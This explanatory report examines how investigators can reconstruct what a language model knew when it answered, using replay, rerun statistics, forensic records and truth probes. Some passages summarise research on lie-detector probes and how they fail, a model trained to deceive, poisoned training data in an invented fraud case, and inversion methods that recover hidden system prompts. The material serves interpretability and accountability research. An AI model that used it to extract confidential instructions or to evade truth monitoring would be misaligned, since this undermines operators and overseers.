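# Reconstructing What a Language Model Knew When It Gave a Past Answer

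## What it means to ask what a model knew when it answered

Reconstructing what a language model knew means determining, after further training has changed the model, what information it held when it gave a particular answer, whether that information shaped the answer, and where the information came from. Developers usually keep training, correcting and replacing their models, often under the same product name, so anyone who questions an answer months later is probably dealing with a different system.

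### How a model arrives at an answer

A language model is a neural network, a large set of simple numerical units joined in layers. Each connection between units has a number called its weight, and large models have billions of weights. Millière and Buckner (2026) explain in *The Philosophy of Language Models* that training works by prediction. The network takes in text and computes a probability for every token (a word or part of a word) that might come next, and an algorithm then adjusts the weights to reduce the error. This pretraining, on up to trillions of words, produces a base model, which continues text fluently but does not reliably follow instructions. Post-training on sample conversations and on responses that people have ranked turns the base model into an assistant.

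Training on an article about German politics makes only small changes to the weights, the numbers that the model also uses for everything else. As a result, nothing in the weights looks like a list of facts. Developers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, at intervals during training, and a released version is normally one checkpoint from a long series.

After release, a model's weights usually stay fixed. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) point out in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* that a standard model starts every conversation in the same state, with no memory of earlier ones. The context varies. It is all the text the model receives before it answers: the user's question, earlier turns, any documents or search results, and often instructions from the company running the service, which the user may never see. A model can use a new fact from its context for the rest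 of the conversation without any change to its weights.

Chance comes in as well. For an answer *a* that consists of the tokens a₁, a₂ … aₙ, the weights and the context *q* together fix a probability:

P(a | q) = P(a₁ | q) × P(a₂ | q, a₁) × … × P(aₙ | q, a₁ … aₙ₋₁)

The software then usually picks each token at random according to these probabilities, which is called sampling. A setting called temperature controls how strongly sampling favours the most likely tokens. The same weights and context can therefore produce different answers, and a transcript records only one of them.

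### The chancellor example

Suppose that in June 2025 a user asks a model who the chancellor of Germany is, and the model answers Olaf Scholz, although Friedrich Merz took office in May. The developer then trains the model further, and the later version answers Merz. The exact version that gave the wrong answer is the original model, A, and the version after the further training is the later model, B.

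Several explanations fit A's answer. The training text may have ended before May, or may have contained no report of the change. A may also have encoded the change but failed to recall it, because Scholz had been chancellor for more than three years and the training text would have named him in that office far more often than Merz. Or A may have had the right name available but answered otherwise because of its instructions, for instance if the company running the service had told it to answer only from a handbook printed in 2024. The wrong name may also have come up by chance. If A gave Scholz a probability of 0.7 and Merz 0.25, about one user in four would have read the right name.

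Dates complicate the case because a model can't get the current date from its weights. A model whose training text stopped in April 2025 could have learned that Merz's party had won the February election and that he was about to become chancellor. If the context stated that it was now June, the model might infer the right answer without having read that he took office. Without a date in the context, it would have little basis for that inference.

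The histories matter for judging the answer. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) note in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that a model with a knowledge cutoff may be wrong about an event, and they reserve the term "known falsehood" for cases where the model believes one thing and outputs the opposite. By that definition, an A that had never read of Merz was mistaken. An A that had the right name and followed the handbook is harder to classify, since it may have been reporting the handbook correctly.

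### Encoding, use and origin

Three questions are easy to confuse: what A had encoded, what A used to produce this answer, and which training data put that information there.

A model can encode information without using it, as Millière and Buckner illustrate with grammar. Given "The keys to the cabinet", a model should continue with "are" and not "is", so it needs to track whether the subject is plural. Researchers can train a probe, a small separate classifier, to read that property off the model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes while processing text. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but the model might not use it to produce the output. To show that the model relies on it, researchers have to erase it and check whether the model then gets verbs wrong, as it does in the experiments that Millière and Buckner cite. Similarly, an investigator could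 find information about Merz's chancellorship in A's activations and learn nothing about why A answered Scholz.

Knowing what information a model used in its answer also doesn't establish what its weights encoded. If the investigator shows that A copied the name from the handbook in its context, that explains the answer completely, but it doesn't show whether the weights held Merz, Scholz or both.

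Origin is independent of both. An article on Merz's swearing-in may have been in the training data without leaving a trace that any test can find, and the April model described above could have answered Merz without any such article. Even a perfect list of the documents that pushed A towards Scholz would not show whether A had also encoded Merz. If A were proven to have encoded Merz, the source could still be a news report, an encyclopaedia page or a handful of post-training conversations. Estimating how much each training example contributed to a given behaviour is a separate task called training data attribution.

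### Encoded and accessible knowledge

Encoded knowledge is all the information stored in a model's weights. Accessible knowledge is the part that the model produces in response to an ordinary question.

Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, turned this distinction into a test that needs no access to the weights. They took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To test encoding, they gave the model the passage leading up to a fact and had it either complete the sentence or answer a question about the fact. To test what they call knowing, they asked four questions without the passage, covering the fact in both directions (for example, what a band did and which band did it) with two wordings for each. The model answered every question eight times and passed if more than half of its gradable answers were right. A fact counted as encoded if the model passed either encoding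 task, and as known only if it passed all four questions. This standard for knowing is stricter than accessibility in the ordinary sense, where answering one natural question may be enough.

GPT-5 and Gemini 3 encoded 95 to 98 per cent of the facts, but could not recall 25 to 33 per cent of them when they had to answer without intermediate reasoning. Across the 13 models tested, reasoning before answering recovered 40 to 65 per cent of the facts that a model had encoded but could not recall directly. It is therefore plausible that A had encoded the change of chancellor but failed to recall it. The percentages do not apply to this case, because Calderon and colleagues deliberately left out facts that change with time, such as who holds an office.

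A model may fail a test of this kind even though it knows the answer, so failure is weaker evidence than success. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) asked three open-weight models of seven to nine billion parameters roughly 1,700 factual questions and sampled 1,000 answers to each. They trained a linear classifier to score candidate answers from the models' internal states. They defined knowledge of a fact as the share of pairs of correct and incorrect answers in which the correct one scores higher. By that definition, scoring answers from the internal states revealed on average 40 per cent more knowledge, in relative terms, than the best scoring method based on the models' output probabilities. For 9 per cent of the questions, the classifier ranked the correct answer above every incorrect one even though the model had never produced it in 1,000 attempts.

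For A, this means that even a thousand answers of "Scholz" would not prove that Merz was missing from the weights. However, the classifier is separate from the model, and Gekhman and colleagues trained it on other questions with known answers. It shows that the internal states carried usable information, but it is weaker evidence about whether the model itself could have used that information. Prompts can also elicit more knowledge than plain questions do. In *The Truth Beneath the Tokens*, Baser, Yeo and colleagues (2026) placed a learned prefix before the question and raised factual recall in three models by an average of 53.9 per cent without changing the weights.

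### Standards for ascribing a belief

Believing something requires more than encoding it. *Are language models rational?* (2024) distinguishes a model's knowing about the world from our learning about the world by consulting the model. It uses the example of a dictionary, which people learn from even though it doesn't know anything. In this report, a belief is an internal state that tracks whether something is true and consistently guides the model's answers and actions.

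Herrmann and Levinstein proposed four standards for deciding whether an internal representation deserves the name. They treat each as a matter of degree.

- Accuracy. What an investigator reads off the representation should be mostly right on settled questions where the model ought to have true beliefs, such as whether Paris is in France.
- Coherence. The readings should respect logic and survive rewording. High confidence that Merz is chancellor should go with low confidence that Merz is not.
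- Uniformity. One decoding method should work across subjects, for cities as well as for the sizes of numbers.
- Use. The representation should help to determine the output, so that altering it from true to false makes the model's performance worse.

Some researchers argue that neither accuracy nor coherence alone is enough to show that a probe tracks truth. In earlier work, they examined probes that read truth off a model's internal states with over 80 per cent accuracy on common facts. When they added negated sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy fell to between 40 and 60 per cent. The probes had picked up something that correlated with truth in the original dataset. Coherence has a similar weakness, because a probe that tracked "most Westerners believe this" would be nearly as consistent as one that tracked "this is true".

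The chancellor case carries this risk. A representation of "most texts assert this" would agree with the truth on almost every settled fact and so pass an accuracy test on those facts, but it would still point to Scholz in June 2025. An investigator who took it for A's belief could be wrong in the very case under investigation.

Herrmann and Levinstein also expect beliefs to stay somewhat stable within a conversation, but they hesitate to require any stability across a change of weights. If they are right, good evidence that B holds a belief is not by itself evidence that A held it.

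### Chalmers's thought log

The philosopher David Chalmers argues in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that knowing which concepts are active inside a system is not enough. If the concepts "kill" and "humans" are active, the system might be representing an instruction to kill humans or an instruction not to, and it might hold that content as a goal or as a belief about someone else. Researchers therefore need to know the system's propositional attitudes, meaning its attitudes toward complete propositions, such as beliefs, goals and degrees of confidence. Chalmers describes a record of these attitudes, which would make it unnecessary to reconstruct what a model knew when it answered.

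Chalmers proposes "thought logging", in which one system uses the computational facts about another, and relevant facts about that system's environment, to list its attitudes over time. A full list could be infinite, since a system that believes one thing arguably also believes endless trivial consequences of it, so the log might record only the attitudes active at a given moment. Reason logging would also link each attitude to the earlier ones that gave rise to it. For A, an entry might record a judgement, with confidence 0.7, that Scholz is chancellor, and link it to the answer.

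Chalmers places lasting beliefs in a network's weights and active judgements in its activations. A's weights could therefore contain a lasting belief about Merz that never became active in the June conversation. No general thought logger exists, and Chalmers calls building one a long-term project. Most current methods the paper reviews either test one proposition at a time or find concepts rather than whole propositions.

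Such a log would also have to record confidence as something other than the probability of a word. If told to answer from the 2024 handbook, A could give the token "Scholz" a probability of 0.99 while having little confidence that Scholz was still in office. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, consider it plausible that models have degrees of confidence but find the evidence inconclusive. They warn that current experimental techniques may give false readings even if models do have them.

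### Whether there is always a fact to recover

Some critics object to asking what a model knew at all. Shanahan argued in *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022) that the bare model only generates likely continuations of word sequences, and that sentences expressing propositions are not special to it in the way they are to people. Herrmann and Levinstein reply that this confuses what training rewards with how the trained system achieves it. Humans are partly the product of selection for reproductive success, yet they still track the truth in many matters. This reply keeps the question open but does not show that any model has beliefs, and Herrmann and Levinstein accept that there may be no representation that meets their standards for belief.

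A narrower objection does more damage to reconstruction, which is that there may be no fact about which of several beliefs a system held. Smith and colleagues hold that a system has a belief to the extent that ascribing the belief helps to predict its behaviour, and they observe that several ascriptions may predict equally well. In their example, a person who has left a keycard at home could be said to believe that it is on the bed, in the bedroom or in a coat pocket. Similarly, "Scholz is chancellor in June 2025" and "Scholz is chancellor as far as the training text goes" lead A to the same answer when the context gives no date. If A still exists, asking it again with the date added would partly separate the two, but might also change the state that the investigator wanted to measure. Smith and colleagues found that when a prompt told Google's Gemini that it was a different model, Qwen,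 the effect was hard to dislodge, and they interpret this as a real change of belief.

It is also unclear who would hold the belief. The weights serve many conversations at once, each with its own context. In his talk *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers assigns what he calls quasi-beliefs to a virtual entity tied to one conversation's memory, not to the abstract model. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) found that one inferred degree of belief predicts much of what highly capable models do across differently worded tasks, but also that beliefs shift meaningfully as a single instance reasons.

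It is therefore best to speak of belief only where doing so predicts something, such as how A would have answered a differently worded question. *Defining Knowledge* (Fierro, Dhar and colleagues, 2024) compared the field's use of "knowledge" with the definitions in epistemology and found inconsistencies and gaps, which is a reason to state which notion each test measures. Other questions about A have definite answers whatever one thinks about belief. A's weights and context fixed both the probability of "Merz" on that day in June and the activations that led to the answer.

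### What the developer kept

How much of this anyone can still find out depends on the surviving records, which fall into four cases, from most to least complete.

1. The developer kept A's exact weights and the complete logs, including the hidden instructions and the sampling settings. An investigator can replay the answer, which means feeding the recorded input and output back through A to recompute its probabilities and activations. Resampling is also possible: letting A continue many times from a recorded point, for instance with the handbook instruction removed.
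2. A itself is gone, but checkpoints from shortly before or after it survive, along with the training data. The investigator can search the data for reports of Merz taking office and test whether the neighbouring checkpoints had encoded them. What held for A remains an inference from its neighbours.
3. Only B survives. B answers Merz, which it may have learned after June. Any trace of A's state has to come from a model that further training, or a knowledge edit (a targeted change to the weights meant to replace one fact with another), has since altered.
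4. Only the transcript survives. The investigator can compare the answer with the news of the time and with whatever the developer published about A's training cutoff, but has no model to question and may not even have the instructions that A received.

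## Re-running the model version that gave the answer

Replay is the most direct way to examine a past answer, because it uses the same network that produced it. A copy of A's weights is not enough, though. To replay the chancellor answer, an investigator would need these records:

- The exact weights, at the numerical precision the service used. Providers sometimes run a quantised copy, which stores each weight in fewer bits and can give slightly different outputs.
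- The whole context, including the hidden instructions (the system prompt), the conversation, retrieved documents, tool results and any text that the software inserted automatically.
- The full output, including reasoning that the user did not see.
- The sampling settings: the temperature, any limits on which tokens the sampler may choose, and the random seed, which is the number that starts the random number generator.
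- A routing record, if the service chooses between several models for each request.
- The version of the serving software and the type and number of processors.

If the date in the system prompt is missing from the record, a re-run can mislead an investigator. In *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026) tested whether small open-weight models give the same output on different graphics processors (GPUs). The standard template for Llama 3.2, one of these models, inserts the current date into the system prompt, so the prompts were no longer identical when a test ran past midnight. In the worst case, about 38 per cent of them gave different outputs on different GPUs, whereas none would have with a fixed date. The date matters even more in the chancellor case, because a replay using today's date instead of the original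 one in June 2025 could change A's answer for reasons unrelated to hardware.

### Which records survive, and who holds them

Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, treat the problem as one of forensics, meaning an investigation after an incident whose findings must stand up in court or before a regulator. Forensic investigators collect the evidence that disappears soonest first. For AI systems, the paper proposes this order, from most to least volatile:

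1. The memory of the AI processors, which holds the activations. The system may overwrite it during a single request.
2. The assembled context that the model received.
3. Network traffic and tool calls in transit.
4. The memory of the host computer, including the state of the software that manages the model.
5. Logs of requests and responses.
6. The document stores that the system searches, which change as people add and remove documents.
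7. Saved records of an agent's actions, and its stored memory.
8. Checkpoints and weights.
9. Training data and the records of how the developer produced the model.

Losing the activations is less serious when the model can be re-run, since anyone with the context, the output and the weights can recompute them. The service must have logged the context, however, because no one can regenerate it afterward.

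The investigator's level of access also matters. Normally only the developer has white-box access, which means holding the weights, training data and training records. A company that builds its service on someone else's model has grey-box access, which means it holds its own logs, instructions and document stores but not the weights. A regulator or user usually starts with black-box access, which covers only inputs, outputs and timing. In the chancellor case, the company running the service could find the handbook instruction in its logs, but only the developer could replay A.

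Dehghantanha and Homayoun illustrate this with an invented case in which a financial assistant steers clients towards a fraudulent product. The model's provider traces the behaviour with high confidence to poisoned training examples. The advisory firm can show only that a suspicious document does not reproduce the behaviour by itself. The regulator can demonstrate the harmful behaviour but not its cause, and learns that the provider has already updated the model. No one has yet tested the framework across real investigations.

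Staeves, Jaisinghani and colleagues (2026), in *FALC*, list the traces that an AI system leaves at seven stages: governance and quality assurance, data acquisition, data preparation, model development, integration, deployment, and use. These include records an investigator might overlook, such as dated audit results, version histories, hidden reasoning and billing logs. They then judge whether existing forensic techniques could answer particular questions from these traces.

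| Question | Useful records | Techniques for analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Did someone replace the model during deployment? | Deployment pipeline, packaged software | Established |
| When did abnormal behaviour first appear? | Test and audit results, user feedback, version history | Established |
| What actions did the system take? | Outputs, tool records, logs | Established |
| What state was the training data in when the developer acquired it? | Raw data, access logs | Need adapting |
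| How would the data affect the resulting model? | Raw and prepared data, processing pipeline | New ones needed |
| Did the model memorise certain content? | Final model, checkpoints, training settings | New ones needed |
| Which user input led to an action? | Inputs, outputs, hidden reasoning, logs | New ones needed |

Staeves and colleagues advise investigators to start with ordinary documents and often to leave the model as a last resort, because they know of no reliable method for analysing it. This advice suits a criminal case better than the question of what A knew. Documents could show that A was in service in June 2025 and what instructions it had, but not whether A had encoded the fact that Merz was chancellor. The list may also be incomplete, since its only test was one real case, the US investigation of a 2018 crash involving an Uber self-driving test car.

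### Replay, step by step

A model generates one token at a time because each token becomes part of the input for the next. In a replay, the investigator already has all the tokens, so the model can process them together. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) use this in *DiFR* to check whether a provider ran the model it advertised. They note that a model can often process three to five times as many tokens per second this way as it can generate.

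1. Load A's weights at the original precision, with the original software and, if possible, on the same type of GPU.
2. Rebuild the context token for token, including the hidden instructions and the date.
3. Append the recorded output and run the whole sequence through the model once.
4. At each position, read off the probability of the recorded token and of its alternatives, and save the activations.
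5. Apply the recorded sampling settings and check whether they permit the recorded token.

Because the investigator supplies every token, small numerical differences cannot change the replay's wording, but the recomputed probabilities still contain some error. When Cooper and colleagues switched GPU types at ordinary 16-bit precision, the gap between the two leading tokens shifted by a median of 0.063 in log-probability. If A gave Scholz 0.7 and Merz 0.25, this shift would move Scholz's probability to about 0.69 or 0.71. That would not change any conclusion about the answer, though Cooper and colleagues measured the shift on models of three to eight billion parameters solving mathematics and science problems.

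If the seed survives, the investigator can also reconstruct the element of chance. Most current serving software adds random noise to each token's score and picks the highest total:

chosen token = the token *i* with the largest ℓᵢ + T × gᵢ

Here ℓᵢ is the score that the model computes for token *i*, T is the temperature and gᵢ is noise that the seed determines. Suppose the replay shows that A gave Merz a probability of 0.7 and Scholz 0.25. At temperature 1, the sampler could pick Scholz over Merz only if the noise for Scholz exceeded the noise for Merz by more than ln(0.7/0.25), or about 1.03. The investigator can regenerate the noise and check whether it did. In tests by Karvonen and colleagues, over 98 per cent of tokens matched exactly when provider and verifier shared a seed. Where tokens differed, there were usually only two or three candidates.

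The same comparison can help establish whether the preserved weights are A's. Karvonen and colleagues could detect a copy quantised to four bits almost perfectly from 300 output tokens. Subtler changes, such as compressing the stored intermediate results for the context, took roughly 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect. A two-word answer is far too short for this, so the developer would need many other logged outputs from the same deployment. Without a shared seed, the check must rely on the probabilities alone and can need five to ten times as much text.

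Matching activations are weaker evidence than a matching seed. They show that the activations are consistent with the text and the weights, but a forger could write a fake answer, run A on it and record activations that match just as well.

### Why the same input can give different outputs

Asking A the question again is a separate procedure that often fails to reproduce the original text, even at temperature zero. At that setting the sampler always takes the most likely token, so the output should be the same every time.

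Re-running the same model version on a different type of GPU can produce different numbers because of rounding. Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions can affect the total. With three significant digits, adding 1.00 + 0.004 + 0.004 from left to right gives 1.00, because each small number is lost to rounding. Adding the two small numbers first gives 1.01. A language model performs a huge number of these additions, and different GPU types order them differently.

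The order of additions also depends on other people's requests. Servers combine requests into batches to save time, and *LLM-42* (2026) explains that the batch size can change the order for every request in the batch. The computation may be perfectly repeatable for a given batch, but a user cannot control which batch a request joins. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) points out that fixing the seed does not help, because the seed controls the random choice of tokens and not the arithmetic.

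Mixture-of-experts models add another source of variation. A router in these models sends each token through a few of many sub-networks, called experts. Karvonen and colleagues note that when experts have limited capacity, the choice of experts can depend on the other requests in the batch. A token may then pass through different weights in a replay, so the result could differ from the original by more than rounding error unless the developer had logged the routing.

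The effect on complete outputs is large. In a 2025 test cited by Karvonen and colleagues, Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, ran one prompt 1,000 times at temperature zero on a Qwen model with 235 billion parameters and got 80 different outputs. The group also wrote GPU programs whose results do not depend on batch size. On fixed hardware these programs removed the variation, but according to Cooper and colleagues they make matrix multiplication about 20 per cent slower.

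Cooper and colleagues then compared three GPU types, using three models and four sets of problems. Depending on the combination of model and problem set, 31 to 100 per cent of problems produced a different text on at least one pair of GPU types. On a single GPU type, 6 to 25 per cent of comparisons between runs differed in ten of the twelve combinations, and none differed in the other two. These differences arose only because the batches varied. Their software, ReproFuse, fixes the order of additions in the layers that do most of the computation. It removed every difference between runs on the same GPU type and left only one problem with a different text across GPU types.

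Length explains much of this. If each token has a probability *p* of changing, an output of L tokens changes somewhere with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᴸ. The measurements by Cooper and colleagues imply a *p* of very roughly 0.003 at 16-bit precision when the GPU type changes. At that rate, a ten-token answer would change about 3 per cent of the time and a thousand-token answer about 95 per cent. A short answer about the chancellor would therefore usually stay the same on a different GPU type, but a long chain of reasoning usually would not. Comparing token probabilities between runs, which *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) favours, can reveal drift before any token changes.

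Software that makes runs repeatable has to be in place when the model gives the original answer. If the investigator installs it afterwards, the reruns will agree with one another but may still differ from what the user read.

### What repeated runs can prove

Reruns measure how often A gives a particular answer in a given context. Suppose an investigator runs A 100 times with the June context and it never answers Scholz. If the true rate is *r*, the chance of that result is (1 − r)¹⁰⁰, which drops below 5 per cent once *r* exceeds 0.0295. The investigator can therefore be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below about 3 per cent. For *n* runs without that answer, the upper limit is roughly 3/n.

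The transcript may be accurate even if no rerun reproduces its answer. An answer that A gives once in 200 attempts would probably not appear in 100 reruns, but a service using A that received the question 10,000 times would have given that answer about 50 times.

Replay is much better than rerunning for rare answers. If A gave the recorded wording a probability of 0.0004, for example, one replay would show this, but an investigator would need about 7,500 reruns to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing that wording even once. However, replay gives the probability of only one exact wording. "Olaf Scholz" and "The chancellor is Olaf Scholz" make the same claim but have separate probabilities, and any particular long answer is improbable even if A nearly always makes the same claim. Rerunning the question and sorting the answers by content gives a better estimate of how often A would have named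 Scholz.

Hidden reasoning complicates the comparison further. If A wrote "Scholz has been chancellor since 2021" in its reasoning, the replay may show a probability of 0.99 for Scholz in the final answer. Fresh runs may reason differently and answer Merz half the time. Both figures are correct, but the 0.99 was measured with that sentence in place, so it is weak evidence of what A would have answered without it.

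A high rate also doesn't identify the cause. If A answers "Scholz" in 70 of 100 reruns, the true rate is probably between 60 and 79 per cent, but missing knowledge, failed recall or the handbook instruction could each explain that equally well. To tell these causes apart, the investigator has to change the context and resample, as researchers did when they studied Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5.

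### When the preserved setup differs from the original

Investigators outside the developer usually can't tell whether they are testing A, because a provider may update or retire a model without notice. Dehghantanha and Homayoun identify model version attestation as the missing safeguard. It is a verifiable, timestamped link between an output and the model version, configuration, retrieved material and serving setup that produced it. Without that link, a user who repeats the chancellor question in December and gets "Merz" may be querying B instead of A.

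Even the right weights may produce different output if the serving software has changed. Karvonen and colleagues describe a fault in Anthropic's serving software that went undetected for weeks and kept it from sampling the most likely tokens. Some users who wrote in English received Thai or Chinese characters in reply. An investigator who later ran the same weights on the repaired software would not see the fault, and might blame the model or doubt the transcript. Step 5 of the replay helps detect such faults, because a recorded token that the recorded settings should have excluded, or a run of improbable tokens, suggests that something other than the model's knowledge affected the answer.

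For an open-weight model, identifying the version also requires knowing who ran it, because different companies can serve the same published weights with different results. When Moonshot AI compared outside providers of its open-weight model Kimi K2 with its own reference version, some reached only 61 to 72 per cent similarity on rough measures of how the model used tools.

### Recovering a lost prompt

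If the weights survive but the hidden instructions do not, an investigator might try to infer the instructions from the output. *Language Model Inversion* (Morris, Zhao and colleagues) trained a separate model to recover prompts of up to 64 tokens given to the seven-billion-parameter Llama 2. Using the probability of every possible next token, it recovered 27 per cent of prompts exactly for the base model and 23 per cent for the chat version. Using only the chat version's output text, it recovered none exactly, although about 65 per cent of the tokens overlapped with those in the original prompts. For unfamiliar kinds of prompt, exact recovery fell to between 6 and 11 per cent, even with the complete probabilities.

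A nearly correct reconstruction can be misleading. In one example from Morris and colleagues, the original prompt and its reconstruction differ over whether the assistant must avoid legal or medical advice. A reconstruction that mixed up a 2024 handbook and a 2025 one would be equally fluent and would reverse the explanation of A's answer.

Services rarely log complete probabilities. Morris and colleagues showed that outsiders can sometimes extract them by raising the score of one token at a time until the model chooses it. But the method requires a very large number of queries, all made while the hidden prompt is still in use, so it can't recover the probabilities once the company has changed that prompt.

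In *GPT, But Backwards*, Skapars, Manino and colleagues searched for the exact input instead of training a model to guess it. With access to next-token scores, they recovered 79.5 per cent of short inputs with no false positives. They struggled once inputs reached 15 tokens, and system prompts are usually much longer. Their largest model had three billion parameters.

Testing candidate prompts is more practical. An investigator with A's weights and two possible sets of instructions can compare the probability of the answer under each. The result may be inconclusive for a short answer. If "Scholz" has a probability of 0.99 with the handbook instruction and 0.7 without it, the answer is only 1.4 times as likely with the instruction. A longer answer with more tokens that depend on the instructions could provide much stronger evidence.

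### Duties and promises to keep records

Dehghantanha and Homayoun summarise several relevant duties in the EU's AI Act. Article 12 requires high-risk systems, which include some used in recruitment and credit scoring, to log events automatically so that others can reconstruct how the system functioned. Article 19 covers keeping those logs, and Article 18 covers technical documentation. These rules would not normally apply to a general chatbot's answer about the German chancellor.

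The duties do not apply yet, because the Digital Omnibus on AI, a 2026 European Union regulation amending the Act, postponed them from 2 August 2026. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. The European Parliament's *AI Act* timeline, updated in October 2026, cites delayed technical standards as one reason for the postponement. A type of system that is lawfully on the market before the relevant date can stay there without meeting the new requirements unless its design changes significantly.

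Under Article 73, the provider of a high-risk system must report and investigate serious incidents. According to the European Commission's *Article 73* page, the provider must inform the authorities before any investigation that alters the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. The Commission's draft guidance of September 2025 treats this as a ban on making such changes during the investigation without telling the authorities, according to Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents*. That part of Article 73 does not stop the provider from changing the system once the authorities know, or require it to keep a copy of the old weights.

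Article 73 appears to have applied since 2 August 2026, because the amended *Article 113*, which sets the Act's application dates, does not list it among the postponed provisions. However, the rules that define a high-risk system were postponed, so Article 73 will probably have little practical effect until December 2027.

Anthropic voluntarily committed in November 2025 to keep the weights of all its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. To replay a particular answer, the company would also need the logged context and software that can still run the old model. Conversations often contain personal data, which gives companies a reason to delete those logs. For open-weight models, preserving the weights does not depend on the developer's commitment, because anyone who downloaded them can keep a copy.

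## Measuring what a preserved model believes

Investigators who have A's weights and the full context can replay the chancellor answer and recompute every activation behind it. Even in Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model, that means 4,096 numbers per token at each of 32 layers, and no one can tell what the model believes just by looking at those numbers. Investigators can train a probe on the activations, ask A questions, or use another model to translate the activations into words.

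### How a truth probe works

A truth probe is a classifier that sorts statements into true and false using only the activations they produce. An investigator could apply to A the procedure that Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) used in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*:

1. Collect statements that the model should be able to judge, half of them true and half false, such as "The city of Paris is in France."
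2. Run each one through the model and save the activations of one layer at the final token. Information flows only forward in these models, so only the final token can reflect the whole statement.
3. Train a linear classifier on 70 per cent of the statements.
4. Test it on the remaining 30 per cent, and then on other kinds of statement.
5. Apply it to the disputed claim, here "Friedrich Merz is the chancellor of Germany."

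The classifier computes:

p(true | h) = σ(w · (h − μ)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

h is the list of activations, μ is their average over the training statements, and w holds one learned weight per activation. Researchers call w a truth direction because it points from the false statements towards the true ones in the space of possible activations. The probe outputs 0.5 when w · (h − μ) is 0, and 0.88 when it is 2.

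That 0.88 is the probe's output, not A's own confidence. Levinstein and Herrmann explain in *Still no Lie Detector for LLMs* that training penalises the probe, but not the language model, for inaccurate probabilities. The probe learns to convert whatever it detects into probabilities that reduce its own training loss.

Researchers usually report a probe's performance as AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen true statement scores higher than a randomly chosen false one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

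### What a probe may track instead of truth

Probes that failed on negated sentences had learned something that merely correlated with truth. Levinstein and Herrmann think this is hard to avoid, because people can train a probe only on statements they can label confidently, and nearly all the true ones are also widely believed. More varied training data helps only partly. Levinstein and Herrmann added 550 negated statements about companies, but the probes still did poorly on negated scientific facts.

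Collin Burns and colleagues had proposed a method that needs no labels, called contrast-consistent search. It takes pairs made of a statement x⁺ and its negation x⁻, and trains a probe p to minimise:

[p(x⁺) + p(x⁻) − 1]² + min(p(x⁺), p(x⁻))²

The first term is small when the two outputs add up to 1, and the second is small when one of them is close to 0. Levinstein and Herrmann trained such probes on a LLaMA model with 30 billion parameters. The probes met both conditions well but were right only 50 to 57 per cent of the time, so coherence alone did not make them accurate.

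In one of two replies that Poulis and colleagues describe, Marks and Tegmark found truth directions that carried over to new topics and sentence structures. In the other, Bürger and colleagues explained the trouble with negation by separating two directions, one that tracks truth in all sentences and another that reverses when a sentence contains "not". Poulis and colleagues showed that the balance between the two directions depends on the layer. In Llama 3.1 8B, a probe trained on plain statements about cities was almost perfect on such statements from layer 4. But probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC near 0 on negated statements, so they systematically called true statements false. Probes from the middle layers handled both kinds. The choice of layer can't fully explain Levinstein and Herrmann's result, because they used late layers.

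A simple fact, such as who holds an office, is relatively easy to probe for, but performance fell when the model had to count. A probe trained on statements about two cities scored 0.57 on statements about how many of five cities were in a given country, while one trained on the five-city statements scored 0.82.

In *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, Bhandari, Harshith M R and colleagues (2026) tried to remove some of the false cues that a probe can rely on. They had three models of two to three billion parameters answer trivia questions, then appended the word "True" or "False" to each answer. The probe had to predict whether the appended word was right. Every kind of answer appeared equally often with a right and a wrong label, so the probe couldn't use an answer's length or style to make its prediction. Without retraining, the probes scored 0.68 to 0.74 on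 one new set of questions and 0.57 to 0.68 on another about obscure subjects. They beat conventional probes in five of six comparisons. The models therefore carry some signal about correctness that transfers between datasets, but at 0.57 a probe ranks a wrong answer above a right one 43 per cent of the time. The design also can't distinguish correct answers from often-stated ones, which is the distinction that matters for Scholz and Merz.

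In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) set truth directly against three properties that usually accompany it.

| What a probe may track | How the test opposed it to truth | Equivalent in the chancellor case |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | Examples in the prompt reward false answers, so the model expects another one | Training texts name Scholz as chancellor more often |
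| The belief of a role | The system prompt describes a character who privately believes that 7 × 6 = 13 | The system prompt casts A as an assistant living in 2024 |
| Compliance | The right answer breaks a formatting rule and the wrong one follows it | The handbook instruction makes Scholz the obedient answer |

Von Klinski and colleagues found that each of the eight existing probes they examined failed at least one of these tests. Many also failed on role-play, where models answered as flat-earthers, medieval physicians and other characters who deny established facts. The researchers then trained a linear probe on elementary facts, adding cases in which the answer conflicted with an instruction. It passed all three tests and separated truth from falsehood best under role-play. They aimed to detect what they call default belief, the answer that the model consistently gives as an ordinary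 assistant with no incentive to lie. Default belief is close to what an investigator wants to know about an A that followed the handbook.

A probe can fail even when the information is present in the model's activations. In *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), a probe fitted in the wrong context failed on a model trained to deceive, but a probe fitted on a mixture of contexts recovered the truth perfectly from the same activations.

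Researchers have not settled how much context distorts a probe. Poulis and colleagues found that putting "Is the following correct?" before a simple factual statement produced a truth direction almost unrelated to the original. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) reports that moving statements from plain text into a chat format shifted all the scores but left the direction unchanged. An investigator can allow for such a shift by comparing the scores for "Merz is chancellor" and "Scholz is chancellor" in the same context.

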